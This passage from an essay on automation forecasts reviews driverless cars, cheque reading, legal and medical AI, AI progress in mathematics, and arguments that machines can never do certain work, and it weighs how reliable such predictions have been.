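Stanley won partly because it learned while driving. Its lasers could measure only the ground close ahead, so its program used the measured patches as examples of drivable ground and looked for similar ground farther off in the camera image. In Levy and Murnane's terms, this was an inductive rule, which the car continually re-estimated. The 2007 race was closer to their example because vehicles had to obey traffic laws, merge and give way to human-driven cars.

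Google hired leading members of both winning teams. In October 2010, six years after the book was published, it announced that its cars had driven themselves 140,000 miles on public roads, with a trained driver at the wheel who occasionally took over.

Many people in the industry badly underestimated how long it would take to remove that driver. In December 2015 Elon Musk, the head of Tesla, expected complete autonomy in about two years. In 2016 he promised that a Tesla would drive itself from Los Angeles to New York by the end of 2017, but it did not. Ford announced in August 2016 that it would have cars without steering wheels or pedals in commercial use by 2021, but in 2022 it gave up on Argo AI, the company it had funded to develop the technology. John Zimmer, president of the taxi company Lyft, predicted in 2016 that self-driving cars would provide most of its rides within five years.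 Carr was closer in 2014, when he called Google's hope of selling driverless cars by the end of the decade "probably wishful thinking".

The forecasts failed largely because of rare events. A car can impress in a demonstration by handling ordinary traffic, but without a driver it must also handle events that happen once in many thousands of miles. Bar-Hillel had warned of the same problem in translation.

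Google's project, by then renamed Waymo, opened a driverless taxi service to the public in part of the Phoenix area in October 2020. Fortune reported in November 2026 that Waymo was giving more than half a million rides a week (*Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans...*). In its own analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026, Waymo found 82 percent fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers would have had.

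That is a large difference, but the company calculated it for its own cars, and the result depends on how it estimated the human crash rate for similar driving. It is also weak evidence about deaths. US roads have a little over one death per 100 million miles, so ordinary drivers would have had only about three in that distance.

Rare events still cause trouble. On 11 November 2026 California barred Waymo from freeways after several of its cars entered a stretch closed for construction and one tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo said that nobody was hurt and nothing was hit. After the ban, it paused driverless freeway rides nationwide for the second time that year but continued its service on city streets. Carr's 2014 list of unsolved problems had included unexpected detours and the hand signals of police and road workers. Carscoops reported in *Waymo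 Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (November 2026) that Waymo had also issued two safety recalls, one of them without a fix yet.

### How a driverless car turns left

Waymo's *Learning to Drive* (2018) describes driving as recognising the surrounding objects, predicting what they might do and then deciding how to drive. For a left turn across traffic, a typical system works roughly like this:

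1. The car finds its position on a stored map that shows lanes, stop lines, signals and crossings.
2. Learned programs pick out vehicles, cyclists and pedestrians in the data from cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses. They also track how fast each one is moving.
3. Further learned programs predict several things that each of them might do, and how likely each is.
4. A planning program compares possible actions, such as turning now, edging forward or waiting, and scores them for safety, legality and progress.
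5. The car begins the best one and repeats the whole process several times a second, so it can still stop if a gap closes.

Suppose an oncoming car is 80 metres away and moving at 15 metres a second. At that speed it will arrive in a little over five seconds, so a four-second turn across its path would just fit, unless the other driver is speeding up or a pedestrian is about to step onto the crossing at the far side. Most of the difficulty is in predicting what the driver and the pedestrian will do, and learning from examples helps most with these predictions.

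Examples of good driving are not enough, however. Mayank Bansal, Alex Krizhevsky and Abhijit Ogale (2018), researchers at Waymo, reported in *ChauffeurNet* that a network trained to imitate human drivers still drove poorly after 30 million examples. Good drivers rarely drift out of their lane or nearly hit something, so the network had few examples of how to recover. It improved when the researchers added artificial examples of these situations and penalised collisions in training. Waymo's engineers therefore got past the tacit knowledge problem partly by copying drivers and partly by stating explicitly what a car must not do.

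They also made the task easier. A detailed map provides the locations of lanes and signals in advance, so the car mainly has to detect what has changed. A limited service area lets the company choose which roads and weather conditions its cars face. In unclear situations, a car can send a request to remote staff, who answer questions or suggest a path while the car's software stays in control. The staff can't always keep up with requests. In December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco switched off many traffic signals, and some Waymo cars blocked the road while they waited for staff to confirm what to do.

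Herbert Simon anticipated this approach in 1960, arguing, in Autor and colleagues' summary, that controlling the environment is a substitute for flexibility. Developers gained some of this control without rebuilding the roads, by mapping them and choosing which ones to use. A Waymo car can make Levy and Murnane's left turn with no one at the wheel, but only in places the company has prepared for.

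### Driverless trucks

The driver in the example was driving a truck, and driverless trucks are far behind driverless taxis. Waymo stopped most of its own truck development in 2023. Aurora, a company led by Chris Urmson, the technical director of the winning team in 2007, began hauling freight without a driver between Dallas and Houston in May 2025. Within weeks, the truck's manufacturer asked Aurora to put a person back in the driver's seat. Aurora agreed but said this person would only observe. By October 2025, its trucks had covered about 100,000 driverless miles, roughly a thousandth of what Waymo's cars had driven by then.

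These routes are mostly highway, which has few left turns across traffic. But a loaded truck needs well over 100 metres to stop from highway speed, so its sensors have to detect obstacles at least that far ahead. Another company, Kodiak, began on private roads in the Texas oilfields, where there is little other traffic.

Automation has changed truck driving as an occupation much less than it has changed the task of making a left turn. More than two million people in the United States drive heavy trucks, and many of them also inspect the vehicle, secure the load and deal with customers.

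### The authors' other examples

People remember the left-turn prediction because it was wrong. Levy, Murnane and Autor also named other tasks before anyone knew the outcomes, so their whole list is a fairer test of their judgement.

One of these tasks, reading "scrawled handwriting" on a personal cheque, was already partly automated when Autor and colleagues listed it as nonroutine. *Gradient-Based Learning Applied to Document Recognition* (LeCun, Bottou and colleagues, 1998) described a commercial system that several US banks had used since June 1996 and that read millions of cheques a day. The system found the amount on the cheque, cut the writing into possible characters, scored them with a neural network and chose the most likely reading that made a valid amount. When its confidence was low, it passed the cheque to a person. Banks considered such a system worthwhile if it read half the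 cheques correctly and got fewer than 1 percent wrong.

Autor, Levy and Murnane knew that software could read cheques because they had studied a large bank that used it. *Upstairs, Downstairs* (2002) reported that in 1999 the bank's software read about 57 percent of cheques, printed and handwritten together, and that staff typed in the amounts it could not read. "Scrawled" was therefore a fair description of what was left for people, though that share was shrinking. The 2003 argument also has a gap. Reading cheques was nonroutine by the article's definition, because nobody had written out the rules for recognising a handwritten 7, but a computer could learn to do it anyway.

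The example of a convincing legal brief held up longer, until large language models arrived. Levy and Murnane still listed it as human work in 2013. In *AI-Powered Lawyering* (2025), Daniel Schwarcz and colleagues gave law students six legal tasks and found that an AI model from 2024 raised their productivity by 34 to 140 percent on most of them, with particularly large gains in drafting persuasive letters. That study measured how much AI helped people, but current models can also draft a whole brief. Because they sometimes invent the cases they cite, a lawyer still has to check the brief and take responsibility for it. A New York judge fined two lawyers over invented citations in 2023.

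A doctor's first diagnosis is harder to score. *Building Medical Superintelligence* (Microsoft AI, October 2026) describes a study in *Science* in which the company's system, MAI-DxO, and generalist physicians worked through simulated cases by asking questions and ordering tests. On very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, the system was right 83 percent of the time, while physicians with reference materials were right 36 percent of the time. On more typical emergency cases, the figures were 80 and 47 percent.

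Levy and Murnane's example, however, was an internist talking to a patient, who notices avoided eye contact or an unfinished sentence. In the version of the test that Microsoft published in 2025, another language model held the written case file and released findings on request. Doctors had already examined a patient and put the relevant facts into words, which is the hard part under Levy and Murnane's condition about information. The study is strong evidence that computers can reason from findings to a diagnosis, but much weaker evidence that they can get those findings from a worried person.

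Levy and Murnane's surgical example has held up best. They described two radiologists guiding a stent, a small tube, into a bulging artery near a young man's brain. The computer produced the images, and the radiologists guided the stent by hand. In 2019 a surgeon in Toronto used a robot to place a stent and coils in a brain artery, but the surgeon controlled it from a workstation. Robots have since made such work more precise but have not taken it over.

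Levy and Murnane's janitor example is about visual perception rather than cleaning. A janitor who enters an unfamiliar room has to turn the flat image on the retina into a sense of the space. A four-foot chair ten feet away and a forty-foot chair a hundred feet away look the same in that image, so the janitor relies on experience to tell which it is. Machine-learning programs now do this well. Apple's Depth Pro, released in 2024, estimates distances in metres from a single photograph, using what it has learned about how scenes usually look.

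In a summary of their work, Levy and Murnane listed cleaning buildings among the jobs that are easy for people and hard for computers, and people still do most of it. In 2025, Physical Intelligence showed a robot tidying kitchens and bedrooms in homes it had never entered, but it was slow and sometimes failed.

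## Claims made today, and how far the record bears on them

People still say that machines will never do certain kinds of work. Others reply that such claims have failed so often, as with chess, Go and the left turn, that nobody should trust the next one. This argument is more convincing if the same mistake caused the failures, and two writers have suggested what that mistake was.

Alan Turing, who worked out the theory of the general-purpose computer, tried to explain such claims in 1950, before most of them had failed. *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* lists things that people said no machine would ever do, including having a sense of humour, learning from experience and enjoying strawberries and cream. People seldom gave a reason, and Turing suspected that they were generalising from the thousands of machines they had seen, each useful for one narrow purpose and useless for anything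 slightly different. He attributed many of those machines' limits to how little they could store.

Susskind (2018), in *Re-Thinking the Capabilities of Technology in Economics*, argued that economists had generalised from one method of automation. Autor, Levy and Murnane had assumed that a computer can replace people only where somebody can write out the steps. When programs began to do other tasks, economists explained that machine learning uncovers rules people follow without knowing it. Susskind thought this repeated the mistake, because the programs often find rules that people don't follow. AlphaGo, for example, won its second game against Lee Sedol after placing a stone on the fifth line from the edge, against traditional advice. Susskind would therefore ask whether a task is "routinisable", meaning that a machine could do it by some routine, even one people don't use.

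This diagnosis fits Dreyfus and Autor and colleagues well, since they all argued from what people cannot put into words. Like Levy and Murnane's test, it is less useful for forecasting. Some of Susskind's examples are also weak. He wrote that a type of driverless car appeared two years after the 2003 article, but the 2005 cars drove across a desert, and the article was about city traffic. To counter Autor and Dorn's view that waiting tables was hard to automate, he cited 100,000 tablets that two American restaurant chains were installing, but the tablets take orders and payments and don't carry plates. He also chose all his examples because the claims had failed.

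### The claims that nobody remembers

A "never" claim can be refuted at any time but cannot be confirmed, because a later machine might still succeed. The refuted claims become famous, and people have little reason to repeat the others. This creates a selection effect, a distortion that comes from looking at cases picked for how they turned out.

Suppose experts have made fifty claims that a task could never be automated, and five have proved false. A writer who has heard only of those five sees five failures out of five. Laplace's rule of succession, a simple way to turn such counts into a forecast, puts the chance that the next claim fails at (failures + 1) / (claims + 2). That gives 6/7, or 86 percent, for the writer who knows of five claims, and 6/52, or 12 percent, for someone who knows of all fifty. Nobody has compiled the full list of real claims, so nobody knows which figure is closer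 to the truth.

The lower figure is biased too, because the other 45 claims could still be refuted, and some of them may be only a year old. A fairer measure would count the years each claim has stood. If the fifty claims have stood for twenty years on average, machines have refuted five in 1,000 claim-years, or one claim in 200 each year. Even that assumes a steady rate, and the rate can change.

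People also misread some famous failed predictions. In 1960 Mortimer Taube, a pioneer of computer indexing, wrote that machines "cannot play chess any more than they can play football", a line that collectors of bad predictions like. Taube meant that playing includes seeing the board as a person sees it, and he did not deny that a machine could choose good moves.

### Forecasts written down in advance

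Surveys avoid much of this problem because the organisers fix the list of tasks before anyone knows the results. In 2016 Grace, Salvatier and colleagues asked 352 machine-learning researchers when AI would reach 32 milestones (*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, 2017). The table gives, for six of these, the year by which the respondents thought success as likely as not.

| Task | Even odds by | What happened |
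|---|---|---|
| Fold laundry as well and as fast as a shop employee | 2022 | Not by then; robots shown in 2024 and 2025 were much slower |
| Assemble any LEGO set with general-purpose robot hardware | 2024 | Not by then |
| Translate about as well as an untrained bilingual person | 2024 | Roughly on time for widely spoken languages |
| Write a high-school history essay that earns a high grade | 2026 | About 2023 |
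| Match the best entrants in the Putnam, a university mathematics contest | 2050 | 2025 |
| Routinely prove theorems fit for top journals | 2059 | Largely in 2026, though people still chose most of the problems |

The researchers' predicted dates were too early for the two jobs for robot hands and decades too late for the mathematics. Six rows are a small selection, but Levermore (2023), in *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 “Expert Survey on Progress in AI”*, scored the survey's milestone forecasts more systematically. He used the Brier score, which is the average squared gap between the probability a forecaster gave and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and one who always says 50 percent scores 0.25. The researchers scored 0.21, only a little better than always saying 50 percent. For some milestones, Levermore had to judge whether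 machines had reached them.

A later survey shows how much such dates depend on the wording of the question. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, questioned 2,778 researchers in 2023. The researchers gave even odds that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047, but they did not give even odds that every occupation would be automatable until 2116, although occupations consist of tasks. On the task question, those who named a year for a given probability put the date 17 years away, while those who gave a probability for a given year put it 34 years away. When asked which occupation would be among the last to be automated, respondents most often chose computer and mathematical work.

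Professional forecasters did no better. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022, 89 "superforecasters", people with excellent records in earlier contests, and 80 subject experts predicted future events, including scores on AI benchmarks. The Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the tournament, checked the short-term questions in 2025. On four AI benchmarks, the superforecasters had given the actual results an average probability of 9.7 percent, and the experts 24.6 percent. They had given 2.3 and 8.6 percent to AI winning a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, a standard AI systems reached in July of that year.

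Informed people have recently overestimated how long machines would take to do intellectual tasks, and the tasks on the survey lists were not chosen with hindsight. This is good evidence against claims that a machine will need a very long time. It bears much less on claims of impossibility, because the surveys collected predicted dates.

### When the optimists were wrong

Earlier forecasters erred in the other direction. In *How We're Predicting AI* (2012), Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala analysed 95 dated predictions of human-level AI. More than a third placed it 16 to 25 years after the prediction was made, and experts' predictions were similar to those of non-experts.

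This collection has its own selection effect, since people who expect AI soon are more likely to publish a date. In *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?*, a review for the Open Philanthropy Project, Muehlhauser (2016) found that about 70 percent of the forecasts in one such collection came from three groups, among them the first AI scientists and a close circle of futurists. Computer scientists surveyed in 1972 were more cautious. Of the 67 surveyed, only 27 percent expected adult human-level intelligence within 20 years, and 42 percent thought it would take more than 50.

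Muehlhauser also checked the original texts and found that people often exaggerate the early hype, though there was plenty of it. In 1970, *Life* magazine reported that Marvin Minsky, a founder of the field, had promised a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years. Minsky denied having said it, and the article contains plain errors, such as calling Turing "Ronald". Herbert Simon did write in 1960 that within twenty years machines would be capable of "any work that a man can do", and that famous prediction failed. But in the same passage he also predicted that people would keep their greatest advantage in handling rough, irregular surroundings and in face-to-face service, and this less famous prediction has held up for more than sixty years.

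### Mathematics

Simon had expected a computer to prove an important new theorem by 1967. It took far longer, but the final progress was faster than almost anyone expected. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) reports that when AI models solved five of the six Olympiad problems in 2025, few mathematicians had thought they would get so good so quickly. Even then, it was unclear whether the models would do important research, because Olympiad problems have known answers.

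In August 2026, *Q: How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) counted three problems from five published lists of open problems that mathematicians had solved with AI that year. On 6 October OpenAI released its model's results on 372 open problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that the model fully solved 63 percent of these and special cases of another 27 percent. One of the results was a step towards the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are spaced. A mathematician quoted in Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026) had thought this result "complete science fiction". On 20 November Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, working with the company's Claude models, proved the hypothesis itself. The formal proof runs to 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step (Pagel, *What does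 it mean anymore to be a human mathematician?*, 2026). The researchers surveyed in 2023 had given even odds of AI solving a problem of this class, without human help, by 2050.

djbinder (2026), in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and found that 32 of the top 100 had fallen within six months. That is more than in the whole period from 1992 to 2025. A rough comparison comes from AI Impacts' *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time*, which found that well-known conjectures had a half-life of about 100 years. At that rate, mathematicians would settle about a third of one problem per hundred in six months. The two lists differ, and the half-life covers only conjectures that people remember, but neither problem comes close to explaining a gap of that size.

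AI has probably progressed in mathematics partly because proofs can be checked. Google DeepMind's AlphaProof, which helped reach silver-medal standard at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, trained on its own attempts and learned from those that the proof checker Lean verified. AlphaGo had learned in a similar way from games in which the rules determined the winner. Few other kinds of intellectual work can be checked as reliably, so progress in mathematics may be a poor guide to how soon machines will master work such as diplomacy.

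Successes, like failed predictions, need to be counted as a share of the total. OpenAI gave its model about 4,000 problems and published results on roughly 9 percent of them and full solutions to about 6 percent. That rate is remarkably high for open problems, but someone who hears only about the Riemann hypothesis will overestimate it.

New doubts have replaced the old ones. One is that AI is mainly good at finding counterexamples, which disprove a general statement with a single case. djbinder found that these made up a fifth of AI results on the 300 most-discussed problems, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade. Another is that the proofs contain nothing original, which recalls the last item on Turing's list, "do something really new". Leech and colleagues note that the October paper on the Riemann hypothesis describes its contribution as making two existing methods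 compatible. But human mathematicians often work that way too. Roman Sauer told Proofs and Prompts that a trick from his papers had appeared in OpenAI's "deeply creative" solutions to two unrelated problems.

### Arguments from mathematics

Some current claims rest on mathematics. The oldest uses Kurt Gödel's theorem of 1931, which implies that any consistent formal system containing arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. The philosopher John Lucas and later the physicist Roger Penrose argued that people can see the truth of such statements and so cannot be machines. Turing had already replied to this kind of argument in 1950 that nobody had proved the human mind free of similar limits. Gödel's theorem also does not imply that machines will be worse than people at proving theorems.

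In *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2022, with a second edition in 2025), Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith argue that no computer will match human intelligence or, among other things, master human conversation. They reason that a computer can run only what mathematics can model, and that no equations can describe the brain well enough to predict it, because it is a complex system whose behaviour depends on its surroundings and whose possible states keep changing.

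Even if Landgrebe and Smith are right that nobody can model a brain, their conclusion follows only if a machine has to model a brain to do what brains do. Susskind found the same assumption in the economists, and it goes back to Dreyfus's view that people process information in ways a digital computer cannot. AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol without modeling his brain. Conversation has also become a weaker example. In an experiment that Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen published in 2025, judges chatted for five minutes with a person and a program at once. When GPT-4.5 was instructed to play a character, the judges took it for the human 73 percent of the time. Landgrebe and Smith can fairly answer that five minutes of chat is not mastery, but they do not specify in their argument how long a conversation would have to be for a machine to fail.

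Iris van Rooij and colleagues (2024), in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, make a narrower claim, about building human-like AI by learning from data. They accept that thinking may be a kind of computation. Their proof goes roughly as follows:

1. Imagine an engineer who has perfect data on what people do in every situation and can use any learning method.
2. The engineer must find, in a feasible amount of time, a program of limited size that behaves as people do noticeably more often than chance.
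3. A method that always managed this could also quickly solve problems known as NP-hard, for which most computer scientists believe no fast general method exists.
4. So, unless they are wrong about that, no such learning method exists.

Michael Guerzhoy objected in 2024 that the proof depends on what it assumes about the data. The word "always" is the difficulty, because the proof covers every pattern of behaviour that some program of that size could produce, including bizarre ones. An engineer's program has to learn only the human pattern, which may be much easier. Avrim Blum and Ronald Rivest proved in 1988 that training even a three-node neural network is NP-complete in the worst case, yet engineers now routinely train networks with billions of connections. Dreyfus made a similar mistake about chess, which a machine could win without searching the whole game.

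### Bodies and hands

In *Why General Artificial Intelligence Will Not Be Realized* (2020), the philosopher Ragnar Fjelland takes up Dreyfus's case and accepts that AlphaGo handled a kind of tacit knowledge, but only in the idealised world of a board game. He argues that people learn what they know by having bodies, growing up among others and belonging to a culture, and that computers will not acquire general intelligence because they do none of this.

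Fjelland's premise is largely true of present systems, but programs have acquired more everyday knowledge without a body than his argument suggests they would. A language model, for example, has learned about toy boxes and playpens from people who have handled them. His argument also doesn't rule out a robot that acts in the world and learns from what happens. If he means that even such a robot would lack real understanding, he may be right, but then his claim can't be used to predict which tasks will stay with people.

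Claims about manual skill are more specific. In a 2025 interview, Geoffrey Hinton, one of the inventors of modern neural networks, suggested plumbing as a career because machines would take a long time to match people at physical manipulation. His claim was only about how long this would take. Rodney Brooks, a former director of MIT's AI laboratory and a founder of the robot maker iRobot, argued in *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* (2025) that humanoid robots would not become dexterous through the training companies were then using, which relied largely on videos of people at work. He pointed out that a human hand has about 17,000 touch receptors and that a video records nothing of what they sense. He did not say that no robot would ever be dexterous.

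Brooks's point about the lack of touch data repeats Levy and Murnane's first condition, that someone must get the information into a form a computer can use. Image recognition also lacked data until researchers collected millions of labelled photographs, but touch data is harder to collect. People had already put the photographs online for other reasons, whereas someone has to record touch with special equipment, one grasp at a time. Brooks's reason therefore seems sound for now, though it could weaken quickly if companies put enough robots with good sensors to work.

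The record supports the claim that physical work such as wiring and nursing can never be automated better than it supports the other claims. In 1960 Simon listed rough physical work among the tasks that would be hard to automate, and the researchers surveyed in 2016 were too optimistic about how soon machines would fold laundry and assemble LEGO. Those surveyed in 2023 gave even odds that a robot could wire a new house by 2040, which is later than their dates for most tasks but far from "never". Wiring an old house would presumably take longer to automate, because an electrician has to work out what earlier work is hidden behind the plaster. Nursing combines this kind of work with many tasks that are easier to automate. Software can already draft a patient's notes, but a nurse still has to find a vein or turn someone who is in pain.

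### Work that people keep for people

Some work may stay human even if a machine could do it. Both surveys by Grace and colleagues were about what would be technically possible, and the 2023 one excluded work in which being human is itself an advantage, such as serving on a jury. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, told *Wired* in 2025 that people would not want a robot nurse, because empathy is part of the care. This is a claim about what patients want, so a more dexterous robot would not disprove it. Competitive games are a clearer case because, as djbinder observes, professional Go players can keep playing each other however strong the programs become.

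Laws and preferences can change, sometimes long after the technology is ready. Wimbledon began using cameras to settle disputed line calls in 2007, but did not replace its human line judges with an electronic system until 2025.
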